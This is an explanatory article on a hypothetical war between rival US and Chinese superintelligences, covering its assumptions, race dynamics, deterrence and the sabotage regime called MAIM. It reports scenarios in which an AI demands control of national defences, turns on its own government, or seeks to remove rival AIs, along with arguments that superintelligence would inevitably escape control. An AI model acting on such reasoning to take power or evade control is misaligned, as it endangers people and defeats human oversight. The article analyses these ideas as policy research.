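# War between rival superintelligent AI systems: the scenario, its fictional versions and the reasons researchers call it speculative

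## What the scenario is and what it assumes

A war between rival superintelligent AI systems is a hypothetical conflict between AIs far more capable than any human, each held by a different state. In most versions, the states are the United States and China. No state has such a system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says a race to build one would be profoundly dangerous, but still calls superintelligence "only a theoretical possibility" for now.

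Suppose two hostile states each run a superintelligent AI system. Each system searches the other side's computer networks for vulnerabilities and fixes those in its own. It also designs new weapons and revises war plans whenever new intelligence arrives. Officials in both capitals read summaries of this work but have no time to check the reasoning. Then one system concludes, rightly or wrongly, that the other will soon be able to disable it, so it attacks first. Most of the fighting takes place inside computer networks over a few hours, and the citizens of both states learn of it when the power fails.

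*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, tells a story of this kind with specific dates. OpenAI announces its breakthrough in late 2026. China follows in 2027, partly through theft, and the US government seizes the American systems. Three years of astonishing prosperity follow, during which both sides prepare for war. The American AI then asks for control of all US defence systems, arguing that nothing else can stop its Chinese counterpart, and receives it on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours the Chinese AI judges the threat to be almost certain and responds. The two destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology. Zweibelson uses the story to open an argument, so the dates should carry little weight, but it shows how many separate things have to happen before such a war begins.

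Serious writing on the subject is recent. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) attributes much of the growth in research on advanced AI and war to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It also notes that this research deals almost entirely with great powers, because most writers see conflict between them as the main route to catastrophe. This is why the same two countries appear in nearly every version of the scenario.

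### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. Rendall and colleagues also require most tasks, but they compare the AI with the most competent people. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, requires all or almost all tasks. A few researchers think AGI has already arrived, and some of the disagreement with them is over what the term means.

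Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. (Zweibelson writes "AGI" for systems of this kind, so the two AGIs in the 2030 story are superintelligences in the more common usage.) This definition compares AI with humans but doesn't establish what a superintelligence could do, such as whether it could find every submarine in the Pacific. James Fearon, a political scientist known for work on the causes of war, has asked how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That seems right, but it doesn't help predict how a fight between two such systems would go.

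An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. AI takes over some of the research and engineering behind the next model, the next model does that work better, and each round makes the following one faster. More and better chips can feed the same loop. Much of the speed would come from copying. Zweibelson imagines an AI that writes a competitive doctoral dissertation in a month. A thousand copies would write a thousand in the same month, and whatever they discovered about AI would be used to improve the system. Rendall and colleagues think coding agents' current role in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this process. They also report sceptics' objection that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production before they change anything.

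An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers or operators intend, and misaligned if it does not. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that these intentions can be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. This choice affects whether an aligned system would be peaceful, since an AI perfectly aligned with a government that wants a war will help it win. Solving alignment in that narrow sense would remove the danger of machines starting wars nobody ordered, but it would not resolve existing disputes between states.

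A war between superintelligences is possible only in a multipolar world, where several actors or AI systems of comparable power coexist. Such a war is one way that world could become unipolar, with a single dominant power.

### Five assumptions

The scenario needs all of the following to be true.

1. Somebody builds superintelligence. AGI would not be enough, since systems at roughly human level would leave human generals and diplomats with a large part to play. Forecasts of the arrival date differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report* considers it plausible that by 2030 progress will have stalled near present levels, and also plausible that it will have accelerated dramatically.

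2. At least two states have it at about the same time. How near "about" has to be depends on the speed of progress. If AI improves gradually, a country one year behind can still defend itself. If an intelligence explosion packs decades of research into a few months, a lead of weeks might be too much to make up. Theft could narrow the gap, as it does in Zweibelson's story, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

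3. Each system has military power, either because a government hands it over or because the AI takes it. The handover need not be a single decision like the one in Zweibelson's story. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a gradual version. Human operators at first command drone fleets remotely. As the fleets grow to tens of millions of machines, only AI can keep them in step, so the operators give up almost all control. Leaders who want to look tough then write their red lines into the software. One crossing sets off an automatic counterattack, the counterattack crosses a deeper line on the other side, and the exchange grows into a global war that kills almost everyone. Nuclear weapons may be harder to hand over. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of launch decisions, though Rendall and colleagues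 doubt that every nuclear power would hold to this, and they point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision.

4. Each system acts for its own state, or for goals of its own that clash with the other system's. This sounds like a formality, but it excludes a good deal. An AI might refuse to fight. Two AIs might also turn out to have more in common with each other than either has with its government, and side together against both. Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, give a reason to expect national loyalty instead: whatever universal values the engineers have in mind, politicians will insist on their own. They expect China, for instance, to build in Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

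5. The systems fight instead of settling. For anyone who imagines very intelligent combatants this is the awkward one, because wars are wasteful. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, define a costly conflict as one that ends in a result worse, for every party, than some other result that was available. They then ask why intelligent, rational actors would ever end up there. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* takes a partial answer from the social scientists Jackson and Morelli, who name two preconditions for war between rational actors. The cost of fighting must not be overwhelming, and the parties must be unable to reach an agreement that benefits both and that somebody can enforce. So a superintelligent war needs either an obstacle to agreement that great intelligence does not remove, or at least one combatant that does not mind the cost.

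The scenario can be no more probable than the least probable item on this list. Multiplying five separate guesses would give a misleading estimate, because the items affect one another. A very fast intelligence explosion, for example, would make it more likely that somebody builds superintelligence soon but less likely that two states build it at about the same time.

### Whose war it would be

Carayannis and Draper, who want a treaty to prevent such wars, divide them by whom the AI fights for. They use "ASI-enabled warfare" for a state's use of artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a weapon to gain or keep global domination, and "ASI-directed warfare" for a war the system fights on its own behalf. They describe the first danger as external to the machine, since it comes from the machine's owners, and the second as internal, since it comes from a failure to control the machine's goals.

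A treaty between governments applies directly to AI-enabled war, but it would restrain an AI that had escaped its government's control only if the AI cared about treaties, which Carayannis and Draper hope it might. Alignment research does more to address AI-directed war than war waged by a state using an obedient AI.

One kind of war can also turn into the other. *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Draper's earlier version of the same argument, makes this point, and the later article with Carayannis describes how it could happen. A government takes an AI built with broadly humane goals and hastily rewrites those goals to serve national ends. The AI then has contradictory goals and less reason to trust its programmers, and it learns to treat force as an ordinary option. It may turn on the state, and the danger grows if it has already won the state's war and has no rival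 left to occupy it.

Carayannis and Draper go further and hold that a superintelligence would almost inevitably become independent, whatever controls its builders install. They draw on the researchers Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who argue that any AI with goals that span the whole Earth or reach far into the future will also want to prevail over its actual and possible rivals. A rival can be an obstacle to almost any large ambition, so an AI would have some reason to want rivals out of the way. But the argument does not show that war is the best way to achieve this, and Carayannis and Draper themselves allow that an AI might first seek domination through cooperation.

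Real cases might be hard to classify. In Zweibelson's story, the US government deliberately hands over its defences, which looks like AI-enabled war, but the Chinese AI makes the fatal judgement within hours, and no Chinese official appears in the account of that decision. Critch and Tsimerman instead classify cases by who intended to kill: a state, an institution, an individual or the AI. Their drone war counts as killing by states because leaders wrote the red lines, even though those leaders later want to stop the war and can't. For a war between superintelligences, the more useful test is probably whether either government could call it off.

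Many of the AI-directed wars in this literature are also wars between an AI and humanity. War between two AIs is a narrower subject, in which humans may be allies, bystanders or what the AIs are fighting over.

### Today's military AI

The scenario is easy to confuse with the ways armies already use AI. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza have involved drones that Klare (2024), in *The Killer Robots Are Here. It's Time to Be Worried*, calls the earliest equivalents of "killer robots". These drones perform narrow tasks and have no part in deciding whether to go to war.

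Military command systems come closer to the scenario. The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War*, from 2023, describes JADC2, an American project that gathers data from many sensors, uses algorithms to pick out targets and recommends a weapon for each. In an army test in August 2020, sensors in Arizona tracked simulated enemy forces, computers in Washington state processed the data, and firing instructions reached artillery back in Arizona, reportedly all within 20 seconds. Russia opened a national command centre with a similar purpose in 2014, and China has its own programme. The article calls the likely successors to these systems "robot generals" and presents a scenario in which they fight each other. As designed, though, JADC2 and the Russian centre offer options to officers, who make the decisions.

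The same article discusses the idea of a "flash war", which the defence analyst Paul Scharre modelled on the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another helped push share prices down 10%. Opposing command systems could escalate a conflict in the same way, faster than any officer could intervene. This is a real worry, but it has little to do with superintelligence. Fast, mediocre software on both sides is enough, and a smarter system might be better at recognising the danger, so the case for worrying about superintelligent war has to rest on something other than speed.

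### Where opinion divides

People who have thought about the scenario hold four main views of it, and they part company at different assumptions.

Those who think superintelligence would make war more likely accept all five as real possibilities. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, make it harder to tell who is stronger and increase each side's fear of being overtaken. However, part of their argument concerns a war that starts before either side has superintelligence. Human leaders might attack because they expect a rival state to reach it first.

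Others agree that somebody will build superintelligence, but think a second state would get it too late to matter. By then the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Aschenbrenner's advice that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead depends on a lead bringing that advantage.

A third group expects the machines to reach a settlement instead of fighting. This group can accept all the scenario's other assumptions, including that two hostile superintelligences command two arsenals. Rendall and colleagues mention some of the reasons for this hope. Advanced AI might help monitor arms-control agreements, and it might let states make promises they cannot break.

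The remaining view is that no such contest will arise, though its holders disagree about which of the earlier assumptions fails. Some doubt that superintelligence is coming, or coming soon. Others doubt that two states are racing to build it, and Rendall and colleagues partly agree, since they see little sign that China is trying to get there first. Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent attacker, in which case neither government could make a war winnable by handing its arsenal to a machine.

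## The case that rival superintelligences would make war more likely

Competition over superintelligence could start a war at several points, most of them before anyone has built it. Rendall and colleagues, who made this case at length in October 2026, see three dangers in a race between the United States and China: being overtaken, going to war, and losing control of the AI. Governments faced the first two in earlier arms races, so much of the argument applies old theories of war to a new technology.

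### Why one side's safety looks like a threat

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. The problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, which is nearly the case with AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain this difficulty in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND. Civilian and military AI often do the same things in the same way, so an inspector would have to see a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. A government looking at a rival's new data centre can't tell whether it will be used to design drugs or plan military campaigns, and it may well be used for both.

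Public statements add to the risk of war. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position when the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that such passages give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security. Americans may read them as plans to protect democracy, but Chinese planners have to consider where an eternal 1991 would leave China.

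The dilemma can create a race where none existed. Rendall and colleagues think that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if enough Americans insist that it already has.

### Attacking before it is too late

A state starts a preventive war because it expects a rival to be stronger later. Writers on international relations since Thucydides have treated shifts in power as a cause of war, and an intelligence explosion could produce an unusually large and sudden shift.

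Katzke and Futerman give the neatest version of the argument. They argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI, which a congressional commission recommended in November 2024, using two premises from the people who want to race. One, which they don't try to prove, is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The other is that governments care about survival and understand what superintelligence would do to the balance of power. Together these premises give the United States a reason to build superintelligence first. But if China and Russia are equally rational and well informed, they would see the American project as a threat to their existence and have a reason to stop it by force.

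The trap has three possible ways out, none of them much use to a government that wants to race. The rival might fail to grasp what is at stake, but that contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The project might stay secret, but it is probably too large to hide. Or the rival might hold back because it expects to win, in which case the race is close and the United States could lose it.

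Katzke and Futerman imagine a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyber weapons, conventional weapons or possibly tactical nuclear ones. The attacker would be betting that the United States, a nuclear power that also wants to avoid nuclear war, would limit its response. A government might take that terrible risk rather than accept permanent insecurity at the hands of an unbeatable enemy. It would have to attack before the superintelligence was finished, because on these premises nothing could deter its owner afterwards.

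Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side likes mutual restraint best and races only because it fears that the other will. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing alone 3, a race between both 2, and holding back while the other races 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is then the better choice whenever p is above two-thirds. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better however likely the other state was to hold back. If Katzke and Futerman are right about the states' preferences, each state mainly needs good evidence of what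 the other is doing, and they propose inspections to provide it.

"The Manhattan Trap" argues that inspections would work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This is the paper's weakest claim, because the companies nearest to superintelligence sell their models to the public. Vaynman and Volpe's view that military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart looks closer to the truth. The paper's argument should also persuade only readers who accept both its premises. If military advantages from AI arrive gradually, rivals can keep up and have much less reason to race or attack.

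In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, which reverses the usual story in which the country that is behind attacks. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings. The paper considers AGI that matches or exceeds human performance, so the leader in its scenarios could have a lead worth protecting without being unbeatable.

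Rendall and colleagues have doubts about preventive war. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so officials are likely to dismiss the idea as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not end a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over something that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and the researchers think a government might do so again, especially if it could see a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion. An AI race would also raise the stakes in the existing dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and that dispute could lead to war even without the race.

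The newsletter Import AI concluded from the RAND paper that explaining AI to politicians is risky if peace depends partly on disbelief. Some of RAND's exercises suggest that the worry is reasonable. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would reward the first mover recommended a more aggressive American response, one that would have to bypass the government's normal procedures. By contrast, Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* says that war between modern armies is so competitive that even a perfect intelligence would find few easy victories, and that policymakers who accept this will have less reason for secrecy and haste.

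A war of this kind could therefore happen even if no superintelligence existed, as long as one government was convinced that a rival was about to have one. This part of the argument is hard to fault, but it is unclear how convinced a government would have to be before it attacked a country that could destroy its cities.

### Power that nobody can count

Nobody can count AI capability the way American and Soviet negotiators could count missiles, and Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of it as imprecise and frequently wrong. Two governments with the same evidence may disagree about which of them is stronger. One may already be at a disadvantage without knowing it, because the other has broken into its networks and is waiting. Each side might then go to war expecting to win.

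Fearon, who contributed to the RAND collection, thinks hidden intrusions could also discourage war. A commander who can't rule out an intrusion can't trust any complicated operation to go as planned, which is a reason not to start one. He calls this a mild force for peace, as long as it affects both sides about equally. If one side's AI could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling the other side's communications, that side's commanders would lose this reason for caution. Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic.

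Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks a long and murky period before AGI arrives would be more dangerous than AGI itself. She concludes that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed makes companies and countries cut corners. But states in a race have little reason to be transparent. Transparency could also backfire. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that a country that learns more about an adversary's AI may become more worried.

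### Less time to decide

A race would also speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues think that automated nuclear decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

Much of their concern here is about AI that falls short of superintelligence. They cite Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, who argues that an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy might also trick the system, as people can still trick today's best models. The superpowers spent decades developing procedures for managing the risk of nuclear war, but they have nothing comparable for crises that involve AI more advanced than its users.

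*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published in AI Frontiers, replies that leaders would not hand nuclear decisions to AI. That may be right about formal authority, but it doesn't help a president who has ten minutes to decide, a flood of AI-generated data and no independent way to check it. Rendall and colleagues grant, however, that an AI might decide more rationally than people do. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer of the mistakes that Payne describes, so this danger could be greatest in the years just before one arrives.

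### Could AI cancel a nuclear deterrent?

All these fears become much worse if AI can disarm a nuclear power. A nuclear deterrent works because enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. AI might threaten that deterrent by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, by making missile defence nearly perfect, or by breaking into the networks that carry launch orders. Katzke and Futerman treat the ability to undermine deterrence as necessary for any decisive advantage.

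Fearon argues that AI, including superintelligence, is unlikely to overcome nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear damage, and the weaker side can win if it cares more. If this is right, even enormous economic growth from AI wouldn't let a state invade a nuclear-armed rival.

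An attacker could escape this position only with a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at about the same time. Thousands of components have to work, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. Even if an AI produced a brilliant plan, its owner could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can keep making the problem harder with decoys and random movements, which no AI could predict. If AI made the oceans transparent, the nuclear powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, as a colleague suggested to Fearon. They could also disconnect command systems from outside networks more rigorously and use printed tables of random codes.

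Defence looks even harder. Cheap decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably would strain any missile shield. Even if the shield worked, an enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, as traffickers do with drugs, and Fearon seems sceptical that a superintelligence would catch the smugglers too. States do look for ways around defences. Russian worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield would stop.

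Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI could plausibly improve targeting, but that physics and countermeasures would limit the gains.

Fearon's case is persuasive about whether an attacker could be confident of success, but weaker on timing. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that nuclear weapons mostly give a state time to build a tougher deterrent, and that a state without comparable AI would not build it fast enough. Fearon would presumably answer that an attacker has to build things too, and that factories and training slow everybody down. That holds for gradual progress, but is less certain in an intelligence explosion that also automates the factories. Fearon also makes an exception for mind control. He isn't sure what anyone could do if an AI could brainwash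 or extort the people who run a nuclear command system.

Fearon acknowledges that countermeasures meant to restore a deterrent may bring heightened risks. A missile that takes no instructions after launch is safe from hackers, but nobody can call it back. A nuclear device hidden in an enemy's port could start a war if it were found. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whatever it can do. War could therefore happen even if Fearon is right about the submarines.

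In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) think that winning the race to AGI matters less than advocates of racing suppose, and less than whether nuclear deterrence survives. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, they think, the winner won't rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, they think international security is in grave danger whoever wins.

### Deterrence by sabotage

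Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) share most of these fears and try to turn them into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. Their report, *Superintelligence Strategy*, describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. No government would make a bid if it expected rivals to wreck the project before it succeeded. They think sabotage is so easy that the AI superpowers are already in this situation.

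The sabotage would escalate in steps. Intelligence agencies would first spy on a rival to learn what it is building and where. Next would come covert sabotage, in which an insider tampers with training data or hackers corrupt a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, the attacker would openly launch cyberattacks against a data centre's cooling system or nearby power plants. Physical strikes on data centres would follow, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. The last step would be wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make this order clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They also want states to build data centres far from cities.

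MAIM works only if everyone can recognise a forbidden project, rivals can detect it in time, and sabotage can stop it with tolerable consequences. Critics have disputed all three conditions.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered some of them in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Their red line is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from the AI-assisted kind. The distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply, because coding agents are already part of AI engineering and a laboratory can move gradually from approving nearly everything the agents propose to no longer reading the proposals.

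Detection is harder than with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is visible from space, but a training run that crosses a threshold looks much like one that doesn't. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this its main objection, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also raises it.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reject the comparison between sabotage and nuclear deterrence. They think the race could lead to confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, with far less clarity about the rules. David Abecassis, giving his own views in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Refining MAIM* (2025), compares MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage, with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium whose members would be willing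 to bomb a rogue data centre. Both plans assume that somebody can spot dangerous progress in time, and that stopping it there will prevent smarter-than-human AI. Abecassis sets out what would have to change before MAIM met the conditions for deterrence. A forum essay, *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong*, argues that nuclear retaliation would destroy a country, whereas sabotage only delays or degrades a project. A government that expects an enormous prize may therefore take the risk and start again if somebody wrecks its project.

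Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also suspect that governments would lack the foresight to act against a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that national security officials will understand the stakes, and that a recursion would alarm even a state's allies, because they too would suffer if it got out of control. They add that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. They may be right, but much depends on what leaders expect to lose. In December 2025, Delaney reviewed the debate in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The first premise he examines is that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to remove the Communist Party from power or end China's status as a great power. Leaders who expected something milder would have far less reason to run the risks that MAIM requires.

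### What critics said of MAIM in 2026

Michael Mazarr of RAND accepts that the transition to superintelligence needs a strategy but thinks MAIM is the wrong one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026, he doubts that MAIM's threat of attack is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attack might also come too late, since a state that already had superintelligence could block it.

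His best point compares MAIM with Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides must stay ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence on AI progress, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their data centres and societies much harder to damage. His confidence in this depends on superintelligence arriving through many small steps and at different times in different fields. He concedes that leaders might start to think differently if a single clear threshold appeared. An intelligence explosion could well be such a threshold, so a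 good part of his disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is about how fast AI will improve.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) try to avoid relying on a prediction of how fast AI will advance. They recommend protecting American AI infrastructure and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes.

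If two states reached superintelligence at the same time, the motive for preventive attack would weaken, unless one system was still improving faster than the other. Each side's strength would still be hard to measure and crises would still be short, but the systems might be far better than any government at judging an opponent. Rendall and colleagues write much less about war between two such states than about the wars that might come before it.

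## The case that one state would win before any fight

Many people who take superintelligence seriously doubt that two systems of comparable strength would ever exist at once. They expect that the first state to build one would become unbeatable before its rival finished, so they see the winning state as the danger.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to the book, that his answer depends on how far the leading project is ahead of the next and how quickly AI improves during its takeoff, the climb from roughly human ability to superintelligence. In some past technology races, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead,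 so a takeoff lasting weeks could end before anyone else's began. The winner could then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve the world's major coordination problems.

Aschenbrenner turned this into advice for the American government. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues from the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided munitions and better tank sights. He then supposes that billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.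 At that rate, each year of lead is worth more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would put a rival in Iraq's position. He thinks a few months might suffice if the intelligence explosion were fast enough.

The Gulf War is a favorable example for Aschenbrenner because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition had already built its better equipment and trained with it. He believes superintelligence could disarm even a nuclear power, for instance with mouse-sized drones that sabotage its weapons, but Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike also apply to this claim.

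### How months become multiples

Suppose AI capability doubles every D months, and a follower is on the same path as the leader but L months behind. The leader is then 2^(L/D) times as capable. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of twelve months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. A state might make up for the first gap with a larger army or better allies, but the second looks much harder to overcome.

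A long lead can produce a large gap even at modest rates of progress. With a doubling time of one year, a three-year lead becomes an eightfold gap. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued for the title's claim by analogy with historical cases, though after feedback he soon promised a much-improved version of the argument.

In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time would shrink. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader has 12/(12 − t) times its starting capability after t months. Its advantage over a follower six months behind is (18 − t)/(12 − t), which is 1.5 times at the start, 7 times after eleven months and 61 times about three days before the end of the year. At twelve months the formula gives infinite capability, so something has to slow the real process before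 then. This growing advantage is why Bostrom thought a second project could begin its takeoff before the first had finished and still end up far behind.

These sums leave a lot out. The first two examples hold the doubling time constant, and all of them assume that the follower neither copies nor steals anything. They also treat capability as a single number, so it is hard to know what "64 times as capable" would mean in a war. An AI that found software vulnerabilities 64 times as fast might win quickly, but if it designed submarines 64 times as fast, they would still have to be built.

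### The American lead in late 2026

Published estimates agree that American models are ahead, but they disagree about the size of the lead and whether it is growing or shrinking. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that Chinese models trailed in performance by 9% in May and 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% behind over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure continues the trend that Bloomberg Intelligence found.

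Percentage scores are hard to interpret here, because two models that both score near the top of a test can still differ a good deal on harder work. Estimates in months fit the argument better. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models take effect. These comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can use, so the real gap is wider if American companies are holding back stronger ones.

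A lead of four to nine months would make the United States 1.3 to 1.7 times as capable as China if capability doubles every year, and 16 to 512 times as capable if it doubles every month. The lead looks smaller when measured, as Aschenbrenner does, in years of technological progress. Rendall and colleagues quote the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. At that tenfold speed, a lead of four to nine months equals about three to eight years of ordinary progress. That would be a serious military problem for China, but it is well short of the 20 to 30 years that Aschenbrenner says gave the coalition its victory over Iraq. The present lead would be decisive in his sense only if progress sped up by much more than ten times.

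The gap in computing power is much larger, and it starts with chip production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available as Huawei does in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory factories expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that Nvidia produces about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and will produce about 100 times as much in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. Huawei is still adding capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a directory entry on the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia, estimates that the site has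 the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and will reach the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028.

But China can also use chips from companies other than Huawei, and the gap in installed capacity is smaller. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. American trade policy could also shrink the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest.

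Chips would matter more during an intelligence explosion than they do now, because the researchers would be AIs running on them. A state with five times the computing power could run five times as many copies of the same model, so it might pull ahead even from an equal start. In that case, today's gap in months would understate the American advantage.

### How a follower catches up

China has stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips, partly because algorithms have improved. Better algorithms let a developer get the same capability from less computing, and Aschenbrenner credits them with at least half of AI progress. When researchers publish an improvement, a follower with few chips can use it to reach a level that the leader has already passed. The leader can apply the same improvement to more chips, so publication shortens the follower's delay without removing it. Secrecy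 lengthens the delay. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that American algorithms, if nobody stole them, might within a few years be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger.

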